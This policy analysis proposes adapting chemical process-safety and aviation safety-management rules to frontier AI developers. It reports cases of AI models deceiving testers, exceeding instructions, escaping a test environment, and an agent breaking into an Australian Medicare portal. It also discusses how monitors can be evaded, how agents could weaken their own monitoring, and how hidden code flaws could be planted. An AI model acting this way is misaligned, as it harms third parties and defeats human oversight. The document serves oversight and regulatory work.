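| Maximum intended inventory | How many copies of the model may run at once |
| Safe limits for temperature, pressure and flow | Limits on running time, spending and network access |
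| Piping and instrument diagrams | A map of every system the model can read or change |
| Relief systems, alarms and interlocks | Filters, monitors and shutdown controls |

The entry on mixing is easy to overlook. An agent (a model that carries out tasks by operating software) may be fairly safe with access to confidential files if it can't send anything outside the company, or with an email account if it has nothing confidential to send. An agent with both can leak the files.

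An inspector could test the file by picking a running agent and comparing its actual permissions with the documented ones. An undocumented permission is like a bypass pipe missing from the plant's diagrams.

Safe limits are harder to translate. Engineers can work out the temperature at which a steel becomes brittle, but nobody knows how many copies of an agent a company can safely run. The developer would have to choose a number and record its reasons. OSHA also advises that the instructions for a computer-controlled process describe the software's logic, which may not otherwise be apparent to the operator. A developer can do this for the code around a model, but not for how the model picks its next action.

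### Threat and failure analysis

In the process hazard analysis, an AI developer's team would have to consider how a system could fail, who might attack it, and whether the model might work around its own restrictions. PSM does not list deliberate attack among the topics this analysis must cover.

OSHA suggests that a team choosing a hazard analysis method ask whether the process has run for a long time with little innovation or has changed often. A checklist can miss recent changes, so it is a poor main method for an agent whose model changes every few months. Failure mode and effects analysis, which PSM also accepts, is probably a better fit. In it, the team works out how each component could fail and what would follow.

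The team must also consider whether the safeguards miss the same actions. Suppose an automated monitor misses 10 per cent of harmful actions and a human reviewer misses 25 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, 2.5 per cent of harmful actions get past both. If the reviewer misses everything the monitor misses, 10 per cent get past both, and the reviewer adds no protection. A team that multiplies the two rates without checking for overlap could understate the risk fourfold.

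OpenAI describes threat models for four kinds of severe risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It estimates severity and probability for all except manipulation, where its approach is still at an early stage. It sorts models into capability tiers. A model in the second tier for loss of control, for example, can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. The company treats a single capability test as a lower bound on what a model can do, which is sensible because users often find better ways to draw out its abilities after release.

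Capability tiers are only part of a hazard analysis, because they describe the model and not the job the company gives it. They are also unsettled; OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those for AI self-improvement.

The inspector would ask for the analysis and its assumptions, the names of the team members, and what happened to each recommendation. OpenAI says it also documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. This could be one of the most useful records in the system, because an inspector could check whether any of those conditions has since occurred and whether anyone at the company noticed.

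### Changes to models, tools and permissions

Management of change would cover new training runs, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), new tools, wider permissions and any reduction in monitoring. PSM also requires the employer to decide in advance how long a change will last. This deserves particular attention at an AI developer, because an agent given access to the open internet for a two-week experiment may keep that access after the experiment ends. Setting the permission to expire automatically prevents this.

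A developer could reasonably claim PSM's exemption for a "replacement in kind" when it swaps out a broken server. It shouldn't be able to claim the exemption for a new model version, because no specification of a model's behaviour is complete enough to show that the new version will act like the old one. A newer model that scores better on every published test could still be more likely to exceed its instructions.

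A developer may make thousands of changes a day, and fully reviewing each one would either stop the work or become a formality. Even if research can be governed in this way at all, the developer would need to sort its changes in advance. OSHA's guidance offers a useful precedent by allowing batch plants, which make many similar products, to use one generic hazard analysis where only the proportions of the ingredients vary slightly. A developer could similarly analyse a family of small fine-tuning runs once, fix the range of data and settings that the analysis covers, and fully review anything outside it. The inspector should read the sorting rule closely, since a team could split one large change into ten small ones.

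To test whether staff follow the procedure, the inspector would pick new permissions from the computer logs and look for the request that matches each one. This is easier than at a refinery, where a new bypass valve may have left no record. If 5 per cent of new permissions had no review, a random sample of 60 would include at least one unreviewed permission about 95 per cent of the time.

According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed to revising its model reports if later training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase its risk, and to reconsidering them at least every six months under EU rules. These commitments are weaker than PSM, which requires the employer to assess a change before making it. OpenAI's duty to revise a report after capabilities change depends on someone noticing the change.

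OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, comes closer. It argues that a developer should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a safety case but says it is still working on a framework. If the law required such documentation, an inspector would have a dated document for each stage of training, which is earlier than any American AI law applies.

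### GPT-6.1 Astra and the pre-startup review

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. It scrapped the release over concerns that researchers raised during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

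OpenAI's decision to shelve a finished model is fairly good evidence that its review can stop a product. Shelving a finished model is expensive, and a company that treated its review as a formality would be less likely to do it. But outsiders can't tell from one refusal how many models passed that should have failed. OpenAI also confirmed the decision only after a newspaper had reported it, so they can't assume they would hear about every such case.

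An inspector would ask for a document, dated before the test results, that states how much deception was too much. If OpenAI had set that limit first, the case would be strong evidence of a working system. If people set it after seeing the results, the decision may still have been right, but the same people could have set a looser limit for a more valuable product. The inspector would also check the access logs to see whether anyone inside the company kept using the shelved model.

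For a frontier model, the equivalent of introducing hazardous chemicals comes well before public release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A model like that is dangerous as soon as staff connect it to a network, so OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model at the Critical threshold, whatever the plans for release.

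A developer should therefore hold one review before internal use and another before release. As in PSM, each review should confirm that the system matches its documentation, the procedures are ready, the team has dealt with the recommendations from the hazard analysis, and the staff who will supervise the model have finished their training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* has a similar sequence: containment during research, then alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, then protections against misuse for release. Its governance framework, however, covers models in internal use only in some cases, and then only for the risk that they get around oversight.

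Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The inspector would probably learn most from cases where leadership rejected the group's advice.

### Testing the safeguards

For an AI developer, mechanical integrity would mean regularly testing its monitors, filters, shutdown controls and the security around its model weights. Like equipment that corrodes, these safeguards can become less effective even if nobody changes them. A monitor that recognizes one model's typical behavior may miss that of its successor, and a filter may fail once users find a new way to phrase a forbidden request. The developer should therefore test safeguards after every change of model as well as on a regular schedule.

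The test record can contain almost exactly what PSM requires: the date, the tester's name, the equipment's identity, what the tester did and the result. For a monitor, the identity would include the version of the model it was monitoring. The inspector could then ask for a live test, in which staff simulate an attack and the inspector times how long the alert takes to reach someone who can act on it.

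A clean test result is only as strong as the number of attempts behind it. If a monitor catches all of *n* simulated attacks, the highest miss rate *m* consistent with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, satisfies:

*(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m ≈ 3/n*

If 30 out of 30 simulated attacks are caught, the miss rate could still be about 10 per cent. Lowering that to 1 per cent requires catching 300 out of 300. Both figures apply only to attacks like the simulated ones, and a capable model might do something the testers did not imagine.

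False alarms also take up reviewers' time. Suppose a developer's agents carry out a billion runs in three months and the monitor wrongly flags one run in 100,000. Reviewing the resulting 10,000 false alarms at 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours, or roughly five people working full-time for the quarter. A more sensitive setting with ten times the false alarms would need fifty people. An inspector should ask how many alerts are waiting for human review and how old the oldest one is.

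OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system in which automated checks come first and people respond to what they find. The company tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits its current internal traffic. The audits are important because engineers may have designed the monitors to catch the recorded incidents.

OpenAI has also built a system similar to a refinery's emergency shutdown. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it tracks model workloads across the company's research infrastructure and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room fails, it is supposed to stop the output too, as a fail-safe valve closes when it loses power. The 35 seconds start at the decision, so if a monitor takes ten minutes to raise an alert and a manager takes another twenty to decide, the model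 keeps working for just over half an hour.

Refineries follow engineering codes for pipes and valves, but AI developers have no equivalent code for monitors. An inspector can establish that a monitor missed 4 per cent of simulated attacks, but there is no accepted standard for judging whether that rate is good enough.

### The Medicare breach and incident investigation

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

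| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

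OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of the server's internal files and settings and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or deleted anything. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

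An AI version of PSM's rule on near misses, read literally, might not cover this case, because statistics on medical spending are unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. But an agent that breaks into a server to finish a research task might also break into one at a hospital or a power company. A useful rule would define near misses by the kind of failure: an agent gained unauthorized access, disabled a safeguard or hid what it had done. The developer would have to investigate each one, even if nobody was harmed.

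OpenAI seems not to have known about the breach for the first 54 days, until it searched back through what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It deserves some credit for looking, but the delay suggests that its monitoring at the time did not catch an agent breaking into a government system. The next 29 days of delay are harder to excuse. OpenAI may have spent some of them checking the finding, but it could have sent a short warning first, since anyone else who found the portal's weakness could have exploited it.

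PSM counts its 48 hours from the incident, so OpenAI would have been in breach weeks before anyone there knew what had happened. California counts its reporting period from discovery, which is fairer but favors a developer that doesn't look very hard for incidents. One solution is to count from discovery and require the developer to record how long each discovery took. An inspector who saw repeated 54-day gaps would then know to check the monitors.

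The inspector would request the log of the run, the first alert if there was one, the messages about when to tell Australia, and the investigation report. Under PSM, that report must identify the contributing factors and make recommendations. The employer must resolve the recommendations, go through the report with the staff whose work it affects, and keep it for five years. OpenAI says its incident teams determine root causes and work on longer-term solutions. It says it "may" also hold a retrospective to record lessons and outstanding actions, which a mandate would make compulsory.

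Australia has chosen to legislate and plans to create a new AI safety regulator (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026). According to Information Age, the regulator would be able to penalize companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents. Parliament should replace "rapidly" with a deadline in hours.

### The other eight elements

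The remaining elements mostly translate into ordinary good practice, and some of them fit loosely.

| Element | Duty for an AI developer | Record | Test of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee participation | Include the people who ran the tests in the hazard analysis | Attendance and recorded disagreement | Interview a tester without a manager present |
| Operating procedures | Write instructions for starting, pausing and stopping a training run or agent | Current instructions, with the limits that trigger a stop | Ask the engineer on the night shift to demonstrate a stop |
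| Training | Teach supervisors of agents the hazards before they start | Name, date and how the trainer checked understanding | Run a simulated incident |
| Contractors | Check the security of outside testers, data suppliers and cloud companies | The assessment and a list of contractors' access | Pick a contractor who has left and see whether the account still works |
| Hot work permit | Authorize each test that runs a model without its usual safeguards | Permit with dates, model and containment | Search the logs for such runs without a permit |
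| Emergency planning | Plan for stolen weights or an agent attacking outside systems | Plan, list of contacts and results of drills | Call a listed contact at night |
| Compliance audits | Check regularly that staff follow the procedures | Recent reports and corrections | Retest a fault that the company marked as fixed |
| Trade secrets | Give investigators and hazard teams whatever they need | Log of refused requests | Ask an auditor what the company withheld |

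The closest equivalent to hot work at an AI developer is a test that removes a safeguard to see what the model can do. The agent in the Medicare case lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so a permit would have had to state how the developer contained the agent and which networks it could reach. PSM lets a refinery discard the permit once the work is over, but an AI developer should keep it much longer because it may take months to discover what an agent did.

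Emergency planning fits an AI developer poorly because a runaway agent has no neighbourhood to evacuate and its victims may be on another continent, so knowing whom to contact matters more. OpenAI sent its warning at 2:42 a.m. eastern Australian time to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff did not see it for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator. A developer can't keep a contact for every organization its agents might attack, but it could keep one for each national cybersecurity agency.

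A refinery's contractors work on its site, but an AI developer's contractor may be a cloud company that owns the building and machines used to train the developer's models. The developer can ask for evidence of the cloud company's security but may have little power to inspect it.

OpenAI has gone beyond PSM's audit requirements in one respect. PSM requires only that an audit include someone who knows the process, and that person may be an employee. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces a pilot in which four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols cover secure on-site access, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. This could produce far better evidence than an internal audit every three years. But it is voluntary, and a mandate would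 be most useful if a company wanted to end such assessments.

PSM's requirement to give employees access to hazard analyses conflicts with protecting trade secrets. An AI developer's analysis may contain training methods valuable to a rival. It may also explain how to get past a monitor or obtain dangerous biological advice, so wide access could create a hazard. The company should also keep its account of what a monitor misses away from the agents it monitors and out of the next model's training data. Reading the analysis in a secure room would satisfy most inspectors, but the law should not let the company alone decide which pages they may see.

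### An agent with write access to production code

Suppose an AI developer has an internal agent that proposes software changes, which engineers check and apply. A team wants the agent to apply its own changes to production code, the software that runs the company's live services.

The team starts with a change request that specifies the exact model version and the one code repository the agent may alter. The team's stated reason is that engineers spend 300 hours a week approving routine changes. The permission expires after four weeks and excludes the monitoring software and the access control system. A manager outside the team has to authorize the request.

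Next, a hazard team that includes a security specialist and an engineer who works on the repository carries out a failure mode and effects analysis. Part of the result might look like this:

| Failure | Possible effect | Safeguard | How the safeguard could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent makes an ordinary mistake | The service goes down | Automated tests and gradual rollout | The tests do not cover the faulty case |
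| An outsider hides instructions in a document the agent reads | The agent adds a secret way into the system | The agent reads only approved sources | Somebody tampers with an approved source |
| The agent weakens its own monitoring | Staff can't see what it does next | A separate system blocks it from the monitoring code | The monitor depends on a shared component that the agent can change |
| The agent deliberately plants a subtle flaw | An attacker or the agent uses the flaw later | Review by engineers and a second model | The flaw is too subtle for either reviewer |

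The last row is the hardest. As an example of its second tier for loss of control, OpenAI gives the ability to insert hidden flaws that survive expert review. A developer that can't rule out that its models have this ability shouldn't rely on human review as its main defence. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had, and the invented developer would be wise to do the same.

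The team therefore requires an engineer to review every change during the four weeks, and two engineers to review anything that affects logins or payments. Staff must be able to reverse any change within five minutes. If the monitor goes offline, the agent loses its write access automatically. The team also moves the shared component into a repository that the agent can't alter.

Before the permission takes effect, a pre-startup review checks these conditions on the live system. One tester uses the agent's account to try to change the monitoring code, and the system blocks the attempt. Another triggers the shutdown and times it. A third plants 60 known flaws among the proposed changes without telling the reviewers. They catch 45, a detection rate of 75 per cent with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The manager has to decide whether that rate is acceptable without a published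 standard to go by, then signs the decision and records the reasons, including what would make it wrong.

During the four weeks, the agent makes 1,000 changes and the reviewers find no harmful ones. Under the earlier formula, the highest plausible rate of detectable harm is 0.3 per cent. Since the reviewers catch only about three in four flaws, the true rate could be as high as 0.4 per cent. If the developer then dropped the reviews and let the agent make 2,000 changes a week, as many as eight of them could be harmful. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way when nobody is checking.

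The shutdown control stops the agent from writing more code but leaves the code it has already written in the live service. The monitoring plan therefore needs a way to list and reverse everything the agent changed in, say, the previous week.

An inspector who arrives months later would choose one change at random and trace it back through the log. The log should contain the model version, the instructions the agent received, the test results, the reviewer's name, any alerts and the time the change went live. The agent must not be able to edit the log. The inspector would then search for changes the agent made outside the approved repository or after the four weeks ended, because no approval form would mention them.

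The engineering questions in this example have good answers, while the questions about the agent's behaviour mostly don't:

| Question | Is there an accepted test? | Is there an accepted threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent write outside its repository? | Yes, staff can try it | Yes, it must always fail |
| Can staff reverse a change? | Yes, by a drill | No agreed time limit |
| Do reviewers catch planted flaws? | Partly, for flaws that testers think of | None |
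| Would the agent plant a flaw deliberately? | None | None |
| How many clean changes justify less review? | Only a statistical bound, if behaviour stays the same | None |

If the developer replaces the agent's model in the third week, the count of clean changes goes back to zero. The new model is not a replacement in kind, so it needs its own change request, and the team can't carry over the evidence from the old model.

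## Whether the model suits research organizations

A refinery may run the same unit for decades. Its engineers can look up the properties of every chemical in it, its operators know how it normally runs, and its hazard team can read about accidents at similar units elsewhere. An SMS relies on all of this. Setting a safe operating limit requires knowing where the danger begins, and a change procedure only works if there is a settled design to change from.

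A frontier AI developer has much less useful experience to draw on, because it changes its product constantly, its models can acquire abilities nobody planned, and it has no record of major accidents to study. The danger can also begin during training or internal use, before the company sells anything, as when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. On this view, an SMS could waste researchers' time. Worse, staff with a list of known hazards might stop looking for unknown ones, and outsiders might take the paperwork as proof of a competence that nobody yet has.

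Some safety engineers share part of this concern. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, explain that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use. A humanoid robot in a care home must limit its force when touching frail residents, while in a factory the most important precaution may be a way to disable the same robot before maintenance. A frontier model has no single context, and its users can adapt it after release. Traditional practice also focuses more on the decision to deploy than on later updates. McDermid and colleagues know of no proposed "underlying safety science" for frontier models comparable to the analysis of faults and failures in older industries.

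The objection about unfamiliar hazards is weaker than it first appears. The FAA contrasts an SMS with the older approach of analysing past accidents and correcting their causes, so it expects an SMS to help before an accident happens. Traditional safety methods have also coped with large changes in technology, such as the introduction of composite materials in aircraft, though McDermid and colleagues say engineers are struggling to adapt these methods to AI quickly enough.

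Ziosi and colleagues distinguish problems on which experts disagree from problems where developers have failed to apply methods that experts already accept. A mandate could make developers use the accepted methods, though it can't settle scientific disputes.

### How chemical law treats laboratories

American chemical law already distinguishes research from production, but the distinction would help AI developers less than they might hope. In 1992, soon after OSHA issued PSM, the American Chemical Society asked the agency to confirm in writing that the standard did not apply to laboratory and research operations. OSHA (1992) confirmed that laboratories were not covered, because it defines a laboratory as using less of each listed chemical than PSM's threshold. Other facilities on the same site are still covered if they reach that threshold.

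Laboratories have a lighter rule of their own, OSHA's *Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories*. The employer must write a chemical hygiene plan, which sets out procedures, equipment and work practices to protect staff from the health hazards of the chemicals they use. Work counts as laboratory use only if it meets four conditions:

- one person can easily and safely handle the containers
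- the work involves multiple chemicals or procedures
- the work is not part of a production process and does not simulate one
- protective practices and equipment are available and in common use.

EPA's Risk Management Plan scheme is more lenient about quantity. Under eCFR's *Threshold determination*, a site need not count chemicals, in any quantity, that a laboratory uses under a technically qualified supervisor. But the exemption does not cover specialty chemical production, pilot plants or activities outside the laboratory. EPA says a chemical in a storeroom outside the laboratory counts towards the threshold even if researchers will eventually use it.

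Neither agency exempts a company because it does research. The exemptions depend on the scale, place and purpose of each activity, so one company can run an exempt laboratory next to a covered pilot plant. A training run that makes a model for sale would not qualify for OSHA's exemption, because it is the production process. An experiment with a small, weak model would probably qualify.

A brief experiment with a frontier model is harder to classify. The laboratory exemptions make sense mainly because small quantities limit the harm. A chemist can take ten grams from the storeroom and leave the rest, but an AI researcher who uses a frontier model for ten minutes has access to all of its abilities, so that reason does not apply. EPA's treatment of storerooms suggests that a workable rule would count the model itself, however staff intend to use it.

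### The Texas Tech explosion

On 7 January 2010, a compound detonated in a chemistry laboratory at Texas Tech University. A graduate student lost three fingers and suffered burns and an eye injury. The laboratory was making new explosive compounds for a federal programme on detecting them. The Chemical Safety Board's case study, *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, contains evidence both for and against the view that the model suits research organizations.

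The professors in charge had set a limit of 100 milligrams per batch, but they told only some students and relied on them to tell the others. None of the students the CSB interviewed knew of a strict limit. Two students had been making 50 to 300 milligrams of a nickel compound at a time. They needed more for their tests and worried that separate batches would differ, so they made about 10 grams at once, a hundred times the limit, without asking the professors. Small amounts had not exploded on impact when wet, and the students assumed that a larger amount would behave the same way.

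Federal OSHA rules did not cover the university, but it had voluntarily adopted a chemical hygiene plan. The plan followed OSHA's laboratory standard, so it focused on harm from chemical exposure. Its requirements for written procedures and advance approval did not cover explosions. An AI developer could make the same mistake by writing a thorough plan against biological misuse that hardly mentions AI agents breaking into other companies' computers.

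The CSB concluded that industry's standards for evaluating hazards are "not fully transferable" to academic research laboratories. Its report reproduces an industry chart that recommends a hazard and operability study for pilot plants and routine operation, but not for research and development. For research, the chart recommends looser methods such as a "what-if" analysis, in which a team might ask what would happen if a batch were a hundred times larger. The CSB also found no guidance on managing change in laboratories, where making changes is part of the daily work. It asked the American Chemical Society to develop suitable methods and did not propose extending PSM to laboratories.

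Yet the failures were ordinary ones that any refinery would also be faulted for. About three years earlier, a student in the same research groups had confused two units and made 30 grams of an explosive. A professor divided it into safer amounts, but nobody reported the near miss outside the groups. The university's safety staff inspected laboratories and often found violations, but they had no authority to close a laboratory. A written rule requiring permission to exceed 100 milligrams would still have let the students run small experiments, and a professor could have stopped the large one.

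After the explosion, an expert board recommended a limit of 500 milligrams, based on US Navy guidelines that this amount could injure someone but not permanently. Texas Tech's researchers chose 50 milligrams. AI developers can also set a firm written limit, but they have no comparable figures to base it on. The controls also delayed research, because the universities in the programme stopped their work on explosives until outside experts could audit their procedures. This took about four months at Texas Tech and up to ten elsewhere.

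### Safety management in aircraft design

Aircraft designers also create new products for a living, but regulators still require them to have an SMS. Japan, New Zealand and the European Union had such requirements before the FAA's 2024 rule. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) consulted firms about its version in 2019, and the European Union adopted it for design organizations in 2022.

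The firms disagreed more about the form of the rule than about its purpose. EASA's *Embodiment of the safety management system requirements into Annex II (Part-145)* (2020) reports roughly 1,500 comments after removing duplicates, very few of them about which firms should need a safety management system. Some respondents, mainly American, wanted the system to stay voluntary. Others wanted the design and production rules left "untouched", while respondents with a maintenance background wanted designers to follow the same structure as everyone else.

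EASA mostly sided with the designers. It explained that maintenance rules focus on the organization, whereas design rules focus on the product. A company must show that it can design safely before applying for approval of a new aircraft type. EASA therefore kept the existing design rules and added the missing parts of ICAO's framework. This is a good model for fitting an SMS to creative work. However, it depended on designers already having a system for checking designs and a regulator that approves the result, and American AI developers have no such regulator.

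EASA proposed that the rule apply one year after it entered into force and that firms then have two more years to correct shortcomings. The FAA also gave manufacturers about three years. An airliner can take longer than that to design, but a frontier developer would replace its models several times in that period.

The evidence on burden is thinner. EASA's *Embodiment of safety management system (SMS) requirements into Part-145 and Part 21* (2019) says that the real costs are hard to quantify. It relies on a survey of 293 organizations in design, production and maintenance:

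| Main costs | Respondents | Most significant benefits | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff training | 190 | Better safety culture | 106 |
| Organizational changes | 143 | Better hazard identification | 100 |
| Documentation | 113 | Better communication on safety within the company | 53 |
| Software and other tools | 103 | Better internal reporting | 50 |

Only 31 respondents chose better management of change as a benefit, though a frontier developer would probably need the most help with that task. The answers on benefits come from organizations that already had an SMS, many of which had presumably chosen to adopt one. These answers are fair evidence that aerospace firms find such systems workable, but weak evidence that the systems prevent accidents. The survey also combines designers' answers with everyone else's.

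Small firms had the strongest complaint. EASA expected hiring, new manuals and reorganization to cost them disproportionately, so it exempted from the rule about 250 designers of light aircraft that did not need an organizational approval. A small firm covered by the rule does not need a full-time safety manager if someone else does the job properly.

Industry also wrote much of the detail. Aerospace associations from Europe, North America and Brazil published a common standard, SM-0001, in 2018. EASA found gaps between that version and its own rules, but a 2022 version is now an accepted way to comply, according to the training company Sassofia's guide *SMS Overview Compliant with 21.A.239 Design Management System Regulation EU 2022201* (2024). AI developers could write a similar standard, provided the regulator knows enough to find any gaps.

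### Scaling duties and choosing decision points

A legislature could answer much of the objection by scaling an AI developer's duties to the hazard. Aviation scales them partly to the size of the firm, and the FAA kept its wording on this after proposing to delete it and consulting. Size is a tolerable guide to hazard in aviation because small firms tend to build small aircraft, but in AI ten people with a frontier model could do more damage than a thousand with a weak one. The computing power used in training, which California's law relies on, is a better guide. But it describes only the model, so the duties should also depend on the tools and network access that staff give the model in each experiment.

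The law could also leave researchers' methods alone and require a review at a few decision points, such as the start of a large training run, the first internal use, the first connection to an outside network and the public release. Texas Tech's laboratory needed such a review when the batch size increased. The trigger has to be something anyone can measure. The laboratory had relied on students to judge when to consult a professor, and in this case they judged wrongly.

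Decision points have their own weakness, because a model can gain a dangerous ability partway through a training run. Suppose a run lasts 100 days and the ability is equally likely to appear on any of them. If the developer tests only at the end, the ability will go unnoticed for 50 days on average. Testing every ten days would cut that to five, assuming the tests detect the ability. A large run therefore needs tests at fixed intervals as well as a review before it starts.

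The best reply is that large training runs and deployments are already operations. A large run has a start date, a budget, staff on call and a product at the end. Chemical companies run pilot plants partly to learn how a process behaves, and EPA does not exempt these plants as laboratory work. If training runs were treated the same way, an inspector could check who can stop a run, what the monitors cover and which networks the model can reach. The inspection would not establish whether the finished model is safe, because that depends on science that is still unsettled.

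### When AI leads the research

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution, but such a large rise in six months would change what an SMS has to manage. EASA's proposal lets authorities plan their oversight of design organizations over cycles of 24 to 48 months. If an AI regulator followed that schedule, AI could take over most of a company's research between examinations.

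Training requirements would need the most rethinking. Those in PSM are based on the assumption that an operator who has learned a process will still know it next year. Refresher courses don't work for a model, but a developer can test each version on the work it will do and withdraw permission when the version changes. Human supervisors may also lose the skill to judge research that they no longer do. A developer could have them repeat a random sample of experiments without the model's help and record how often they reach a different result.

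Procedures might improve if AI agents do the research. At Texas Tech, students did not date their notebooks and did not always record how much of each chemical they used, so investigators had to reconstruct events mainly from interviews. An AI agent works from written instructions on computers that can log every action, so an inspector could compare the log with the instructions line by line, provided the agent can't edit the log. The instructions should set limits rather than list every step, because much of a research agent's value comes from choosing its own steps.

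Accountability has to stay with people, because an AI model has no licence that a regulator could revoke. But a person's approval means little if they had no time to think. A researcher supervising AI agents that run 200 experiments in an eight-hour day would have 2.4 minutes to review each one. If software could reliably set aside the 198 that stay within agreed limits, the researcher would have four hours for each of the other two. An inspector could then pick one of those two and ask the researcher to explain, without the AI's help, why it was safe to go ahead.

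Automation also makes it easier for one fault to spread. McDermid and colleagues describe an AI system's ability to speed up AI research as a potential common cause of several other risks. If one model writes the training code, designs the safety tests and reviews the results, a single flaw in it could affect all three. The developer should give at least one of those jobs to people or to a substantially different model, because a newer version of the same model might well share the flaw.

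### Plant, design office and laboratory

Different parts of a frontier developer resemble different kinds of organization, so a mandate could treat them differently.

| Part of the developer | Closest comparison | What the mandate should require |
|---|---|---|
| Running released models and internal agents, and storing model weights | Plant | Constant monitoring, review before changes, emergency drills and inspection of live controls |
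| Large training runs | Pilot plant | Review before the start, tests at fixed intervals and someone on duty who can stop the run |
| Turning a trained model into a product | Design office | Independent checks of the design, evidence about the model as well as the process, and warnings to customers about later faults |
| Experiments with small, weak models | Laboratory | A short written plan, firm limits, shared reports of near misses and safety staff who can stop work |
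| Experiments with frontier models | Laboratory with a plant's inventory | Freedom of method, inside containment strong enough for the model |

The case for a full SMS is strongest for the plant-like work, where staff repeat tasks and an inspector can test the controls. In the design office, a careful team can still design a dangerous product, so a regulator would have to examine the model as well as the process records, just as aviation authorities examine the aircraft. In the laboratory, the written plan is useful mainly for keeping experiments small enough to limit the harm from a mistake.

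Companies would have an incentive to call as much of their work "laboratory research" as they could. The law should therefore define the categories by things an inspector can measure, such as computing power, the model's tested abilities and its access to networks.

Work also moves between the categories. A researcher might try a new training method on a small model, and the company might use it in a frontier run days later. The duties should become stricter when the method enters the frontier run, much as a chemical counts towards EPA's threshold once it is outside the laboratory. A chemical company can mark the boundary with a door, but an AI developer would need software that keeps new code or data out of a large run until someone has reviewed it. An inspector could test the boundary by tracing one method used in the latest model back to the first experiment.
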